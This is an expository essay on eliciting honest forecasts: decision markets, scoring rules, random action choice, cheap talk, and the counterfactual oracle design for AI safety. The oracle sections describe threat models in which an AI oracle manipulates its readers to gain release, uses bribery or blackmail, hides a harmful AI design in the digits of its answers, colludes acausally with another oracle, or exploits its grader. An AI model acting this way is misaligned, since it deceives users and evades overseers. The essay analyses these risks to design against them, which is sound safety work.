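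The company could not discover this lie by checking calibration. Over many such decisions, the actions it took with a forecast of 25% would succeed 25% of the time. It would score only honest, accurate forecasts, because all the false ones would be about actions it never took.

Forecasters who are rewarded for improving on earlier forecasts, as traders in a prediction market are, have a further motive to misreport. Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A manager will hire whichever of two developers the market rates more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A newcomer believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, and so earns nothing if the manager hires B, because B's forecast needs no correction. If the newcomer raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires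 A and the newcomer collects the reward for correcting A's forecast.

### Honesty through random choice

Chen and colleagues prove that a scheme can make honesty about every action the single best report only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose that, after some set of forecasts, the company will certainly not take action 1, and that two forecasters agree about action 2 but disagree about action 1. Nobody will ever see an outcome of action 1, so any given report has the same expected score for both forecasters. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't match both of their beliefs about action 1.

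This form of the theorem covers markets, where other people's forecasts may determine the decision. For a single forecaster, Chen and colleagues allow rare exceptions. Some forecasts may rule out an action, but each has another forecast arbitrarily close to it that gives every action some chance of being chosen.

Sometimes choosing the action at random does not remove the incentive to lie unless the score also changes. Suppose the company follows the forecast nine times in ten and otherwise takes the other action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster's expected score is then 0.9 × (−0.693) + 0.1 × (−0.562) = −0.680. If it instead reports 0.2 for action 1, its expected score is higher, at 0.9 × (−0.562) + 0.1 × (−0.916) = −0.598, where −0.916 is the expected score for calling a 50% event 20% likely.

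The remedy is to divide each score by the probability with which the company took that action. Honesty then earns

0.9 × (−0.693/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.562/0.1) = −1.255,

and the lie earns

0.9 × (−0.562/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.916/0.1) = −1.479.

The probabilities cancel, so both rows count in full whichever action the forecasts favour. The forecaster can no longer gain by influencing the company's choice, and it loses about 0.22 by misreporting action 1. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If the assistant might grade any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

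The company thus has to ignore the forecast sometimes to keep the forecaster honest. In a simpler scheme, the company could make a small share of its decisions at random and score the forecaster only on those. The forecaster would then earn its whole reward from cases where its forecast did not affect the decision. Oracle designs that score only answers hidden from people use the same idea.

### What random choice costs

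As the chance of departing from the forecast shrinks, the company loses less through bad actions, but the scores become noisier. For Othman and Sandholm's example, using the divided logarithmic score, the trade-off looks like this.

| Chance of taking the other action | Project's chance of success | Standard deviation of an honest forecaster's score | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 2.1 | about 90 |
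| 1% | 49.75% | 7.3 | about 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | 23.3 | about 10,900 |

The last column gives the number of decisions needed for the standard error of the average score to fall to 0.22, the advantage of honesty over the lie. With fewer decisions, luck can easily hide the difference. Hudson similarly notes that smaller probabilities require more training data in machine learning.

Honest advice about a project may be worth a two-percentage-point drop in its chance of success. But if one of the actions would ruin the company, even a 0.1% chance of taking it could be too high. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, or that they always know the exact probabilities the formula requires.

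The company also takes a financial risk if it pays forecasters according to their scores. When it takes an action that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, the method multiplies the score by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) lists highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses among the method's drawbacks. Chen and colleagues proved in the earlier paper that the worst-case loss has no limit if some action's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party.

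Such swings also make it less plausible that forecasters care only about their average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule can make honesty best for a forecaster indifferent to risk but not for one that dislikes risk. The payer can correct for this by adjusting the payments, but only if it knows how strongly the forecaster dislikes risk.

Finally, the forecaster has to believe that the company will use the lottery. Chen and colleagues point out that the company doesn't have to fix its probabilities in advance, as long as forecasters expect every action to have some chance of being chosen. But a company that has just heard that an action would fail has good reason to skip the lottery. The forecaster again has an incentive to lie if it expects the company to do this.

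### Paying the forecaster in shares

Othman and Sandholm proved that a company with a single forecaster can't replace the lottery with a better scoring rule if that rule treats all outcomes alike. No such rule ensures that the company always takes its preferred action and hears the truth about it. One solution is to stop treating outcomes alike and reward the forecaster for good ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a recommendation instead of a full table, and paying the forecaster a percentage of the profit. The forecaster then wants what the company wants, and the company can always follow its advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out what else the company could learn in this way. Suppose a successful project is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The forecaster recommends an action and reports its expected value, *m*. It receives *m* shares in the project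 and pays *m*²/2 for them. If the true expected value is *q*, its expected gain is

*mq* − *m*²/2,

which is highest at *m* = *q*, where it equals *q*²/2. An honest recommendation of action 1 is therefore worth 0.125 to the forecaster, compared with 0.031 for action 2. The price of each further share rises with the number already bought, so the forecaster stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, and in doing so reveals its estimate.

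Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the scheme must work for every possible belief, the company can give the forecaster a strict incentive to name the best action and its expected value, but nothing more, such as how risky that action is or how likely a particular outcome would be. A reward for getting those details right would favour predictable actions. For example, if the best action had four equally likely outcomes and a bad action had one certain outcome, an honest forecaster would expect a quadratic score of 0.25 if the company took the best action and 1 if it took the bad one. With several forecasters, the company also has to stop any of them from betting against the project, since a forecaster who did so would profit from giving bad advice.

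Boeken and colleagues recover some of the detail by assuming the company knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some gap Δ. The company can then pay the forecaster the project's value plus Δ times an ordinary strictly proper score, with both value and score scaled to between 0 and 1. This accuracy bonus is too small to make a worse action attractive, but it still rewards an honest forecast for the action the company takes.

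The gap is essential. Suppose one action is an even gamble between 0 and 1, worth 0.5 on average, and another yields 0.49 for certain. With a bonus weight of 0.2 and a squared-error score, the forecaster expects a total reward of 0.65 from the gamble and 0.69 from the sure thing, so it recommends the sure thing even though the gamble is worth more on average.

Paying the forecaster in shares requires the company to put a number on how good each outcome is. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the outcome may change what the users want or their ability to report it honestly. Shares also give the forecaster a reason to want the project to succeed, which removes part of oracle AI's appeal.

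### Setting forecasters against one another

Hudson keeps the even treatment of outcomes and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. If the company takes an action that is easy to predict, all the forecasters' scores rise by the same amount and their rewards don't change.

Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances in Othman and Sandholm's example, and for each action the company believes the more favourable of their two forecasts. If both are honest, the company takes action 1 and each receives zero. If the first understates action 1's chance of success as 20%, the company still takes action 1 because of the second's forecast. The first then receives −0.916 − (−0.693), a loss of about 0.22. If both understate action 1, the company takes action 2 and both receive zero, but either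 could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast. A forecaster who overstates action 2's chance of success as 60% gets the company to take it, but loses about 0.25 to a rival who said 25%.

Hudson proves that this holds in general. Whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the company takes its preferred action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all forecasters alike can achieve this, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Developers would have to build the competition into training deliberately, as Hudson did with small models.

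Forecasters can be honest about actions the company doesn't take, but they don't have to be. A very bad misreport can backfire, because a rival can then profit by persuading the company to take that action. The company can get strict honesty about more actions by choosing at random among those it would be willing to take. This is much better than choosing at random among all actions, because the company never has to risk the disastrous ones.

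The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Without that assumption, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose two forecasters agree that developer B has a 75% chance of finishing on time. The first knows that developer A has a 70% chance, while the second thinks it is 55%. If both report honestly, the company hires B and neither gains. If the first reports 76% for A, the company hires A. Under the squared penalty, the first forecaster's report is off by 6 points and its rival's by 15, for an expected gain of 0.15² − 0.06², or about 0.019. The first forecaster therefore gains by steering the company toward the action it knows more about than its rival, as the newcomer in the developer market did. Two copies of one AI model might share nearly all their information, but they would probably share their mistakes too, and competition between them would not expose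 those mistakes.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary scores such as the squared penalty, whose expected value includes the event's own uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), as well as the squared error in the report. A forecaster that selects the action can lower its expected penalty by choosing an action that makes the event more predictable.

They prove that no ordinary score can overcome this if the company could use any rule for turning forecasts into actions. For example, the company might take the predictable action only when it hears a badly wrong forecast. The forecaster would then misreport even about the action the company takes.

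Their solution is to subtract the uncertainty and penalise only the error. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts then have an expected penalty of zero whichever action is chosen, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice of action.

To subtract the uncertainty of an event, the company first has to estimate it. Boeken and colleagues show that repeated outcomes are enough. If the company takes the same action *n* times after the same forecast *p*, and a share *s* of the attempts succeed, it charges

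(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The penalty requires at least two attempts. If the forecast is an honest 50%, the penalty is −0.25 when one attempt succeeds and the other fails, and 0.25 when both turn out the same way. These cases are equally likely, so the average penalty is zero. If the report for the same action is 20%, the average is 0.09, which is the squared error (0.3²). A single pair of outcomes gives a very noisy measure, but the incentive depends only on the average.

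This method suits decisions that a company makes many times under the same conditions. It doesn't work for a merger or a one-off project, which yields a single outcome. It also leaves forecasts for rejected actions unscored. The forecaster no longer gains by calling action 1 hopeless, but it doesn't lose by it either, so a slight preference for action 2 would be enough to bias its report.

Wang and Pfeiffer score forecasters without using the outcome. Suppose the company has a noisy signal, such as a pilot test that is right two times in three. It asks the forecasters to predict the test result and scores them on that, so their scores don't depend on which action it takes. An action with a 50% chance of success has a 50% chance of a favourable test, and one with a 25% chance of success has a 41.7% chance. The company can therefore work out each action's chance of success from the forecasts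 and always take the better action.

For this to work, the company must keep the test result secret until the forecasts are in, and then report it truthfully. A weak signal also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. Under the squared penalty, treating a 50% action as a 20% one would add 0.09 to the expected penalty if the company scored forecasts against the actual outcome, but only 0.01 if it scored them against this test.

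### A forecaster that cares about the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about its score and any shares the company gave it. A division head who forecasts demand for a new product may also want the company to develop it.

If nobody scores the forecast, the division head can say anything without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk, and the work on it began with a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Suppose the chance of high demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and only the division head knows it. The company wants the budget, as a percentage of the maximum, to equal that chance, but the division head wants it ten points higher. If the company believed exact forecasts, the division head would add ten points to each, so the company has no reason to believe them.

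In Crawford and Sobel's model, with squared losses on both sides, the division head can still credibly convey whether the chance is below or above 30%, but nothing more precise. The company responds with a budget of 15% or 65%. At a chance of exactly 30%, the division head's ideal budget is 40%, halfway between the two, so the division head has no reason to shade the message in either direction. If the two sides' ideal budgets differed by 25 points or more, the company could learn nothing from the message.

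In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that receives both a strictly proper score, which penalizes dishonest reports, and a reward for winning approval. They prove that if the chance of approval varies with the agent's stated confidence, an honest report is no longer always its best one.

Suppose the company develops the product if the forecast of high demand is at least 60%, and approval is worth 0.04 to the division head, in the same units as the squared penalty. A division head who believes the probability is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty by reporting 60%, and gains 0.04 from the approval. The division head therefore gains by reporting 60% for any belief between 40% and 60%, and the company develops the product in all these cases.

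In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier shows how to remove the forecaster's motive to sway the decision. The company pays an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, here 0.04 each time the company approves development. The division head then has no stake in approval and gains only from the score. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes an honest report at least as good as any other has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know the company's threshold, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards which decision the company made.

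The company must know how much the forecaster cares, but even a rough idea helps. If it deducts 0.03 when the true benefit is 0.04, the remaining 0.01 makes lying worthwhile only when the forecaster's belief is between 50% and 60%. These lies do limited harm because the company is almost indifferent between the two decisions near its threshold. Boutilier therefore recommends scoring rules that penalize misreports most steeply near the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

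Boutilier argues that a company will normally have some idea of what a division head wants. This is harder to claim about an AI model, because models with quite different motives can behave identically in training. Compensation also works only if the model values the reward that the company deducts from. Boutilier's analysis covers only events that the decision can't change, such as demand for a product. If the decision changes the odds of the event, the company also faces the problem that it can't score forecasts about actions it doesn't take.

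The forecaster's stake in the product affects its choice of report only if the report can change the company's decision. If the company will do the same thing whatever the report says, the stake adds the same amount to the expected reward of every report, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one over another. Under a strictly proper score, the honest forecast is then again the single best report, however much the forecaster cares about the product.

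This depends on the forecaster expecting to be ignored. Suppose the division head thinks the company might apply its threshold to the forecast. Someone who believes 50% will then lie if the chance of that exceeds one in four, because the lie lowers the expected score by 0.01 but gains 0.04 if the company applies the threshold. If the chance is only 1%, lying is worthwhile only for beliefs between 58% and 60%. Without a score, lying carries no penalty, so even a 1% chance is enough to make anyone with a belief below 60% report a higher figure.

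A forecaster with a strong stake and one with none would therefore give the same reports on scored questions that both expected the company to ignore. The company can't tell from a good record on such questions which of the two it would be relying on once it let the forecasts decide its actions.

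## Oracle designs that reward only unread answers

A company can keep a forecaster honest by making a few decisions at random and scoring only the forecasts for those decisions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar idea to an AI system that might be far more capable than its users. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

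### Why an oracle might steer its readers

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Some safety proposals also confine the system to a "box" with a single output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke pointed out that even a perfect box would let the answers out. An oracle that understood its readers well enough might use those answers to gain more control. It could try bribery, blackmail or a show of benevolence, or give answers whose side effects eventually led to its release.

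The oracle could cause harm without bearing anyone ill will, because an accuracy score rewards a forecaster for making events easier to predict. An oracle would gain most by controlling the events or the machine that checks them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless within a week, and collects its full reward when alarmed investors bankrupt the company. The forecaster in the bank-run example had a similar incentive but could only choose a number, while an oracle that writes free text has many more ways to influence its readers.

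Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal model is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one of these outputs would lead people to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward therefore picks such an output. The model assumes that one exists because nobody knew how persuasive future systems would be, and a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in easier ones. It describes what an accuracy reward could encourage in a very capable system, but does not estimate how likely that is.

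### How the counterfactual oracle works

The design changes which answers earn a reward.

1. The users ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months, and specify where the machine will look it up.
2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*, and the system stores it out of sight.
3. A random draw determines whether an *erasure event* occurs. Its probability is small, say 5%.
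4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule *S*.

Write *E* for the erasure event. The oracle's expected reward is then

P(*E*) × 𝔼[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*].

The first factor is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The second is the expected score when nobody reads the answer. The answer can't change *F* then, so 𝔼(*F* | *E*, *o*) = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), and a proper scoring rule makes that value the best answer. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value of *F* it expects if nobody reads its answer. For a yes-or-no event, this is the event's probability in that case.

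Take the project with a fixed point of 70% and an influence slope of 0.3. A forecaster that pays a squared penalty on answers people read would report 85%. With a 5% chance of erasure, the counterfactual oracle's expected penalty is

0.05 × [0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²],

which is lowest at 70%. A report of 85% would still raise the project's chance of success to 74.5% whenever people read it, but the oracle would gain nothing from this.

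The oracle must not be able to predict whether people will read its answer. If it could predict that they would, every answer would earn zero and it would have no incentive to be honest. Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the same precaution for machine learning in general. After the system has responded, developers randomly choose which cases to use for training. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently on the training cases. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* draws the parallel with oracles, where an erasure means that a question has become a training example. Held-out groups in medicine, whose doctors don't see a model's predictions, serve a similar purpose.

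This protection slows learning. With a 5% chance of erasure, the oracle needs about 20,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke partly offset this by letting a single erasure cover many questions and rewarding the oracle with the sum of its scores.

These designs also let the oracle choose which outcome to forecast. Suppose it must name the most likely result of a project and give its probability, and the scoring rule gives an honest report of probability *q* an expected score of *q*². If the project has a 50% chance of finishing on time, a 30% chance of finishing late and a 20% chance of cancellation, the oracle's expected score is 0.25 for naming on-time completion, 0.09 for late completion and 0.04 for cancellation. This preference for predictable events leads the oracle to name the most likely result, because an unread forecast can't influence the project. If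 the forecast could influence it, the same preference would encourage dishonesty.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version without rewards, in which the oracle only predicts the next item in a series of observations. The record of past observations includes a special mark wherever an erasure occurred, and the oracle always predicts as if that mark came next. Armstrong suggests also asking for a prediction without the mark. The difference between the two predictions indicates how much the outcome could change if someone reads the answer.

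### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and each company's profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit.

Consider the company with a baseline of 6. The trained oracle predicts 6, which is correct if nobody reads it. If people read it, the profit is

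0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A prediction of 7.8 would also be wrong, because it would raise the profit to 8.88. The only self-consistent prediction is 10.5, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. An oracle that kept retraining on the profits that followed its published predictions would move from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and settle near 10.5.

The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. Under the formula, reading an accurate counterfactual prediction always raises the profit by 30% of the baseline, so the remaining error should be 1.8 for this company and 7.5 for the most profitable one. If users ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error on read predictions should settle at about 19.

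How much this matters depends on what the users want to know. If they read predictions for all 26 companies, every profit rises by the same percentage, so the ranking stays correct. An investor can still use the predictions to pick the best company, but each predicted profit is about 23% too low.

The experiment shows what the design's answers mean but doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was the company's identity, so it could not have planned to influence anyone. Armstrong later compared four kinds of oracle in simulations.

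### Which arrow each mode cuts

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the design as boxes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing affects another. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer was right. Together they form a path through which the oracle can raise its reward by changing the world.

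The counterfactual oracle alternates between two modes, and each breaks the path in a different place.

| | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode (no erasure) | Yes | No, the reward is always zero |
| Reward mode (erasure) | No, nobody reads the answer | Yes |

The oracle can influence the world only in read mode, but it has an incentive to do so only in reward mode, when nobody reads its answer.

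Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the same idea as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward comes from the other. They point out that ordinary supervised learning has a similar structure. The correct labels don't depend on the system's answers, so training never rewards the system for changing them. After release, the system still answers as if it had no influence, even if it has a great deal.

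These diagrams show only the influences someone thought to draw. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward. The proof can't show whether an arrow is missing, and the most worrying one that might be missing runs from the answer to the grading machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate this machine. A commenter on the *Counterfactual Oracles* post replied that the grader is a physical device, so securing it is much like securing the box. The post's defence is that the grader can be very simple, since it only has to store a number and later measure its distance from another number. This should make it much harder to manipulate than a person. That seems right for numerical forecasts, but less so for long written answers that require a more complicated grader.

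### Answers about a world in which nobody read them

The most obvious objection to the design, illustrated by the company with a profit of 7.8, is that people ask an oracle what will happen and it tells them what would have happened if they had not read the answer. Heitzig argues that this answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone reading it knows that its main assumption is false.

Armstrong replies that the answer at least has a clear meaning. A self-consistent prediction depends on how people will react to it, so a reader who doesn't understand those reactions has little idea what the prediction will be. The counterfactual prediction doesn't depend on reactions to it. The two predictions also coincide for many questions, such as how much rain will fall, where reading the forecast doesn't change the outcome.

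Users sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out to be false, because they hope to prevent the harm. If an oracle predicts that a bridge will fail unless someone acts, and engineers then repair it, the warning has served its purpose. A self-consistent oracle would have to account for the repair and might report that the bridge is safe, which could remove the reason to repair it.

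The design can also save people work. According to the results of a $1,000 contest for oracle questions, the best entries asked what people would have produced if they had done a difficult task themselves. For example, users might ask for the report that a team would write after a month's research. If the answer is erased, the team spends the month writing the report, and the grader compares it with the prediction. Otherwise, the users get the predicted report at once.

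The users must also commit to scoring the answers they don't read. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people do read are only as good as this scoring. If the users ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, or the answer can't be scored. The users therefore need a plan for acting without the answer, and the oracle's forecast depends on that plan.

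For questions that don't fit this format, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth oracle". People read its answers and reward it for accuracy, but it must choose from a short list that those people consider safe. This limits how much harm an answer can do, but it allows self-fulfilling predictions again. If the oracle names a share as next week's best performer, investors may buy it and prove the oracle right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it.

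### When other oracles are running

When an erasure hides one oracle's answer, its users may ask another oracle. Suppose they do this for the company with a baseline of 6, and investors read the second oracle's prediction of 6. The profit will then be 7.8, so if the first oracle accounts for this, it will predict 7.8. If every oracle assumes that its users will replace an erased answer in this way, the only prediction they can all share is again the self-consistent answer, 10.5, even though each oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its own answer.

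Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. One careful company can easily obey this rule, but it is difficult to enforce across a market. A commenter on the *Counterfactual Oracles* post imagines several firms independently building oracles to predict share prices. The firms erase answers at different times, so each oracle learns from a market that is reacting to the other oracles' answers. The commenter suggests that the firms could share one random draw, which would erase all the answers together. With separate draws, three oracles that each had a 5% chance of erasure would have all their answers erased together only once in 8,000 questions.

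Very capable oracles might also exploit this reward scheme deliberately. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two oracles could cooperate without communicating. Oracle A earns a reward only when its answer is erased, and people usually still read oracle B's answer when that happens. B could therefore help A by including in its answer the design of a harmful AI that, once built, would give A the maximum reward. A could do the same for B. If each expects the other to reason the same way, both might include such a design, perhaps hidden in the last digits of a number so that it barely affects their scores.

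The post adds that whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, what they gain and what security precautions their users take. A shared draw should remove the opportunity here too, since nobody would read B's answer when A is rewarded. But it would protect only against oracles whose operators had joined the draw.

One commenter on that post thinks the problem could arise even if neither oracle is trying to achieve anything. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and the other crop yields, and each simulates a world without its own answer but with the other's. Suppose also that both lists of numbers happen to contain the code for the same harmful AI. In each simulation, the other oracle's numbers release this AI, which then arranges prices or harvests to match the simulating oracle's prediction. Both predictions are consistent with the simulations, so an accuracy check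 would not rule them out.

The commenter proposes that each oracle assume its own calculation gives a blank answer wherever it runs, including inside another oracle's simulation. This would break the loop, but the oracle would have to recognise every copy or imitation of its own reasoning, and the commenter admits that these may be hard to define formally.

A single oracle could cause similar trouble if it optimized for its rewards on later questions. It might choose today's answer to influence readers in a way that makes tomorrow's question easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude this by assuming that the oracle optimizes only for its reward on the current question and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The *Counterfactual Oracles* post acknowledges that training might produce a system with goals beyond the current question, and lists this among the design's unsolved problems.

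### Forecasting disasters

Questions about disasters are especially difficult because the disaster may destroy the automatic grader before it records what happened. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing, and half of all failures would also destroy the grader. Of every 100 erased forecasts, the grader would score only 95, and the dam would fail in five of those. The oracle would do best by reporting a risk of about 5.3%, roughly half the true figure. If every failure destroyed the grader, the oracle would do best by reporting zero risk.

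A distant backup grader would solve this problem for a dam, but not for a catastrophe that left nobody to run the backup. The *Counterfactual Oracles* post also raises the possibility that a hostile government or AI takes over the grader. An oracle that expected this might give whatever answer the new owner would reward, even while its present users still relied on it.

Erasures also keep warnings from users. If a warning would always prevent the dam from failing, a 5% chance of erasure means that one question in 200 ends in a preventable failure. Users can make erasures rarer, but the oracle then learns more slowly. They can also restrict erasures to minor hazards and hope that what the oracle learns carries over to serious ones. But the guarantee would no longer cover serious hazards, because an oracle that could recognise them could also predict that its answers would never earn a reward.

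Holtman avoids withholding real warnings by simulating the erasures instead of carrying them out. The oracle uses a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, and works out which answer would best predict events there. Real people then read every answer. The oracle's training data contain no blank screens, so it has to infer how people would behave without an answer. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the matter at hand than a blank screen would have. The accuracy of the forecast then depends on that inference, and there are no erased answers to check it against. The problem of the second oracle also remains, because people in the simulated world might respond to a blank screen by asking someone else.

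### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig would rather answer the question people actually ask, which is what will happen once they have heard the answer. This brings back the choice among several correct answers, and Heitzig thinks the danger lies in that choice.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also hear the answer, which affects how much money the startup gets and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct once announced. The 80% forecast is unstable, because raising it slightly would raise the chance of success by a larger amount.

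As in the bank example, the squared penalty gives the oracle no reason to prefer an honest 10% to an honest 90%, so any slight preference it has could decide which one it reports. The company would probably fail if the oracle reported 10% and survive if it reported 90%. A counterfactual oracle doesn't have this choice. It would report 40%, the startup's chance if the founder hears no forecast, but hearing that forecast would reduce the chance to about 31%.

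Heitzig's solution, a set of probabilities fixed by a rule, depends on finding a rule that singles out one set. A natural requirement is that announcing the set should lead to a probability inside it, but this is too weak. The full range from 0% to 100% always passes, as do 10% alone and 90% alone, so the oracle would still have a choice. Heitzig's stricter test allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on only part of it. Write *f*(*C*′) for the chance of success if people act on the set *C*′. The reported set *C* must satisfy

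*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

In words, the set must contain every probability that could result from someone acting on part or all of it, and nothing else.

Several sets may pass this test, and the oracle must report the one contained in all the others. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that this set exists, because enlarging a set never removes any of the reactions it produces. To construct it, the oracle starts with the founder's chance if she hears nothing, 40%. It adds her chance after hearing 40%, which is 31%, then the results of acting on every combination of those two values, and so on. If the forecast has no influence, the process stops at once with a single honest probability.

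For the founder, the result is every value from 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because the process starts below 80%, the point at which people's reactions begin to push the chance upwards. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every forecast that would come true. Its range of 10% to 90% favours no outcome but gives the founder very little information.

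A third version allows only unbroken ranges. Its answer is simple if a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and if people react to a range no more extremely than they would to the individual values in it. The range then runs from the chance of success without a forecast to the value someone would reach by repeatedly asking for an updated forecast. Heitzig's founder doesn't meet the second condition, because the founder finds ambiguity unsettling. For a founder who did meet it, the range would be 10% to 40%.

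Each rule removes the oracle's choice and leaves it to whoever writes the rule. Heitzig leaves open whether the smallest set or the even-handed one is better.

The oracle must also estimate how people would react to many sets that it never announces, and only its estimate for the announced set can be checked against an outcome. Othman and Sandholm's forecaster could likewise misreport its forecast for the action that the company didn't take, because that forecast was never tested. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict reactions, scoring it only on accuracy, and having a separate program search for the set to announce. This division resembles the one in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal, which aims to build a predictor without goals of its own. The division works if the network only predicts. But a network that chose its estimates to improve its score could misstate people's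 reactions to the unannounced sets, and so influence which set the program announces.

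## Arguments about what training without feedback leaves in a model

A counterfactual oracle learns slowly because it earns a reward only for its rare unread answers. Training on old records gives much the same protection against rewarding influence, without the slow learning. If a company trains a forecaster on projects that finished before the forecaster existed, the forecaster's reports can't have influenced the outcomes, and a strictly proper score favours honesty throughout. But once managers start reading the reports, the forecaster has an influence it never had in training, and its training record doesn't show how it will use that influence.

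### Why ordinary training leaves out the forecaster's influence

Developers usually train models by gradient descent. After each forecast, a program compares it with the recorded outcome and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings in whichever direction would have improved the score. The program calculates how a different forecast would have scored against the same outcome, without accounting for the possibility that a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

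This is still true if people read the forecasts during training. Take the project with a fixed point of 70% and an influence slope of 0.3, where the best-scoring report is 85%. At that report the true chance is only 74.5%, so lowering the report would reduce its error, but it would also make the project harder to predict, and these two effects on the score cancel. Gradient descent on recorded outcomes includes only the first effect, so it lowers the report. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a "stop-gradient" on the outcome, after a programming instruction that makes the training program treat a quantity as constant.

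Developers could also refit the model completely to the outcomes that followed its last report. Its reports would then fall from 85% to 74.5%, 71.4% and 70.4%, and settle at 70%.

Researchers call these two end points *performatively optimal* and *performatively stable* forecasts. A forecast is optimal if no other forecast has a better expected score once each forecast's own influence is included. Here, the optimal forecast is 85%. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have a better expected score against the outcomes that the stable one produces. In symbols, an optimal forecast maximises *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), and a stable forecast *p*\* maximises *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*\*)), with *f*(*p*\*) held constant while *p* varies. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, so they are honest.

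Complete refitting reaches the fixed point from any starting forecast if the absolute value of the influence slope never exceeds some fixed limit below one. For small gradient steps, Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence only for starting forecasts near the fixed point. With more than two outcomes, their proof may also require weaker influence, depending on how unevenly the scoring rule curves.

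If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one refitting reaches. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published. Repeated refitting takes any forecast below 60% to 10%, and any forecast above 60% to 90%. A newspaper whose forecaster starts at 55% will end up publishing a low risk of a run, while one whose forecaster starts at 65% will help to cause a run. Neither forecaster chooses its answer for its score, and neither ends up at 100%, the report that would score best.

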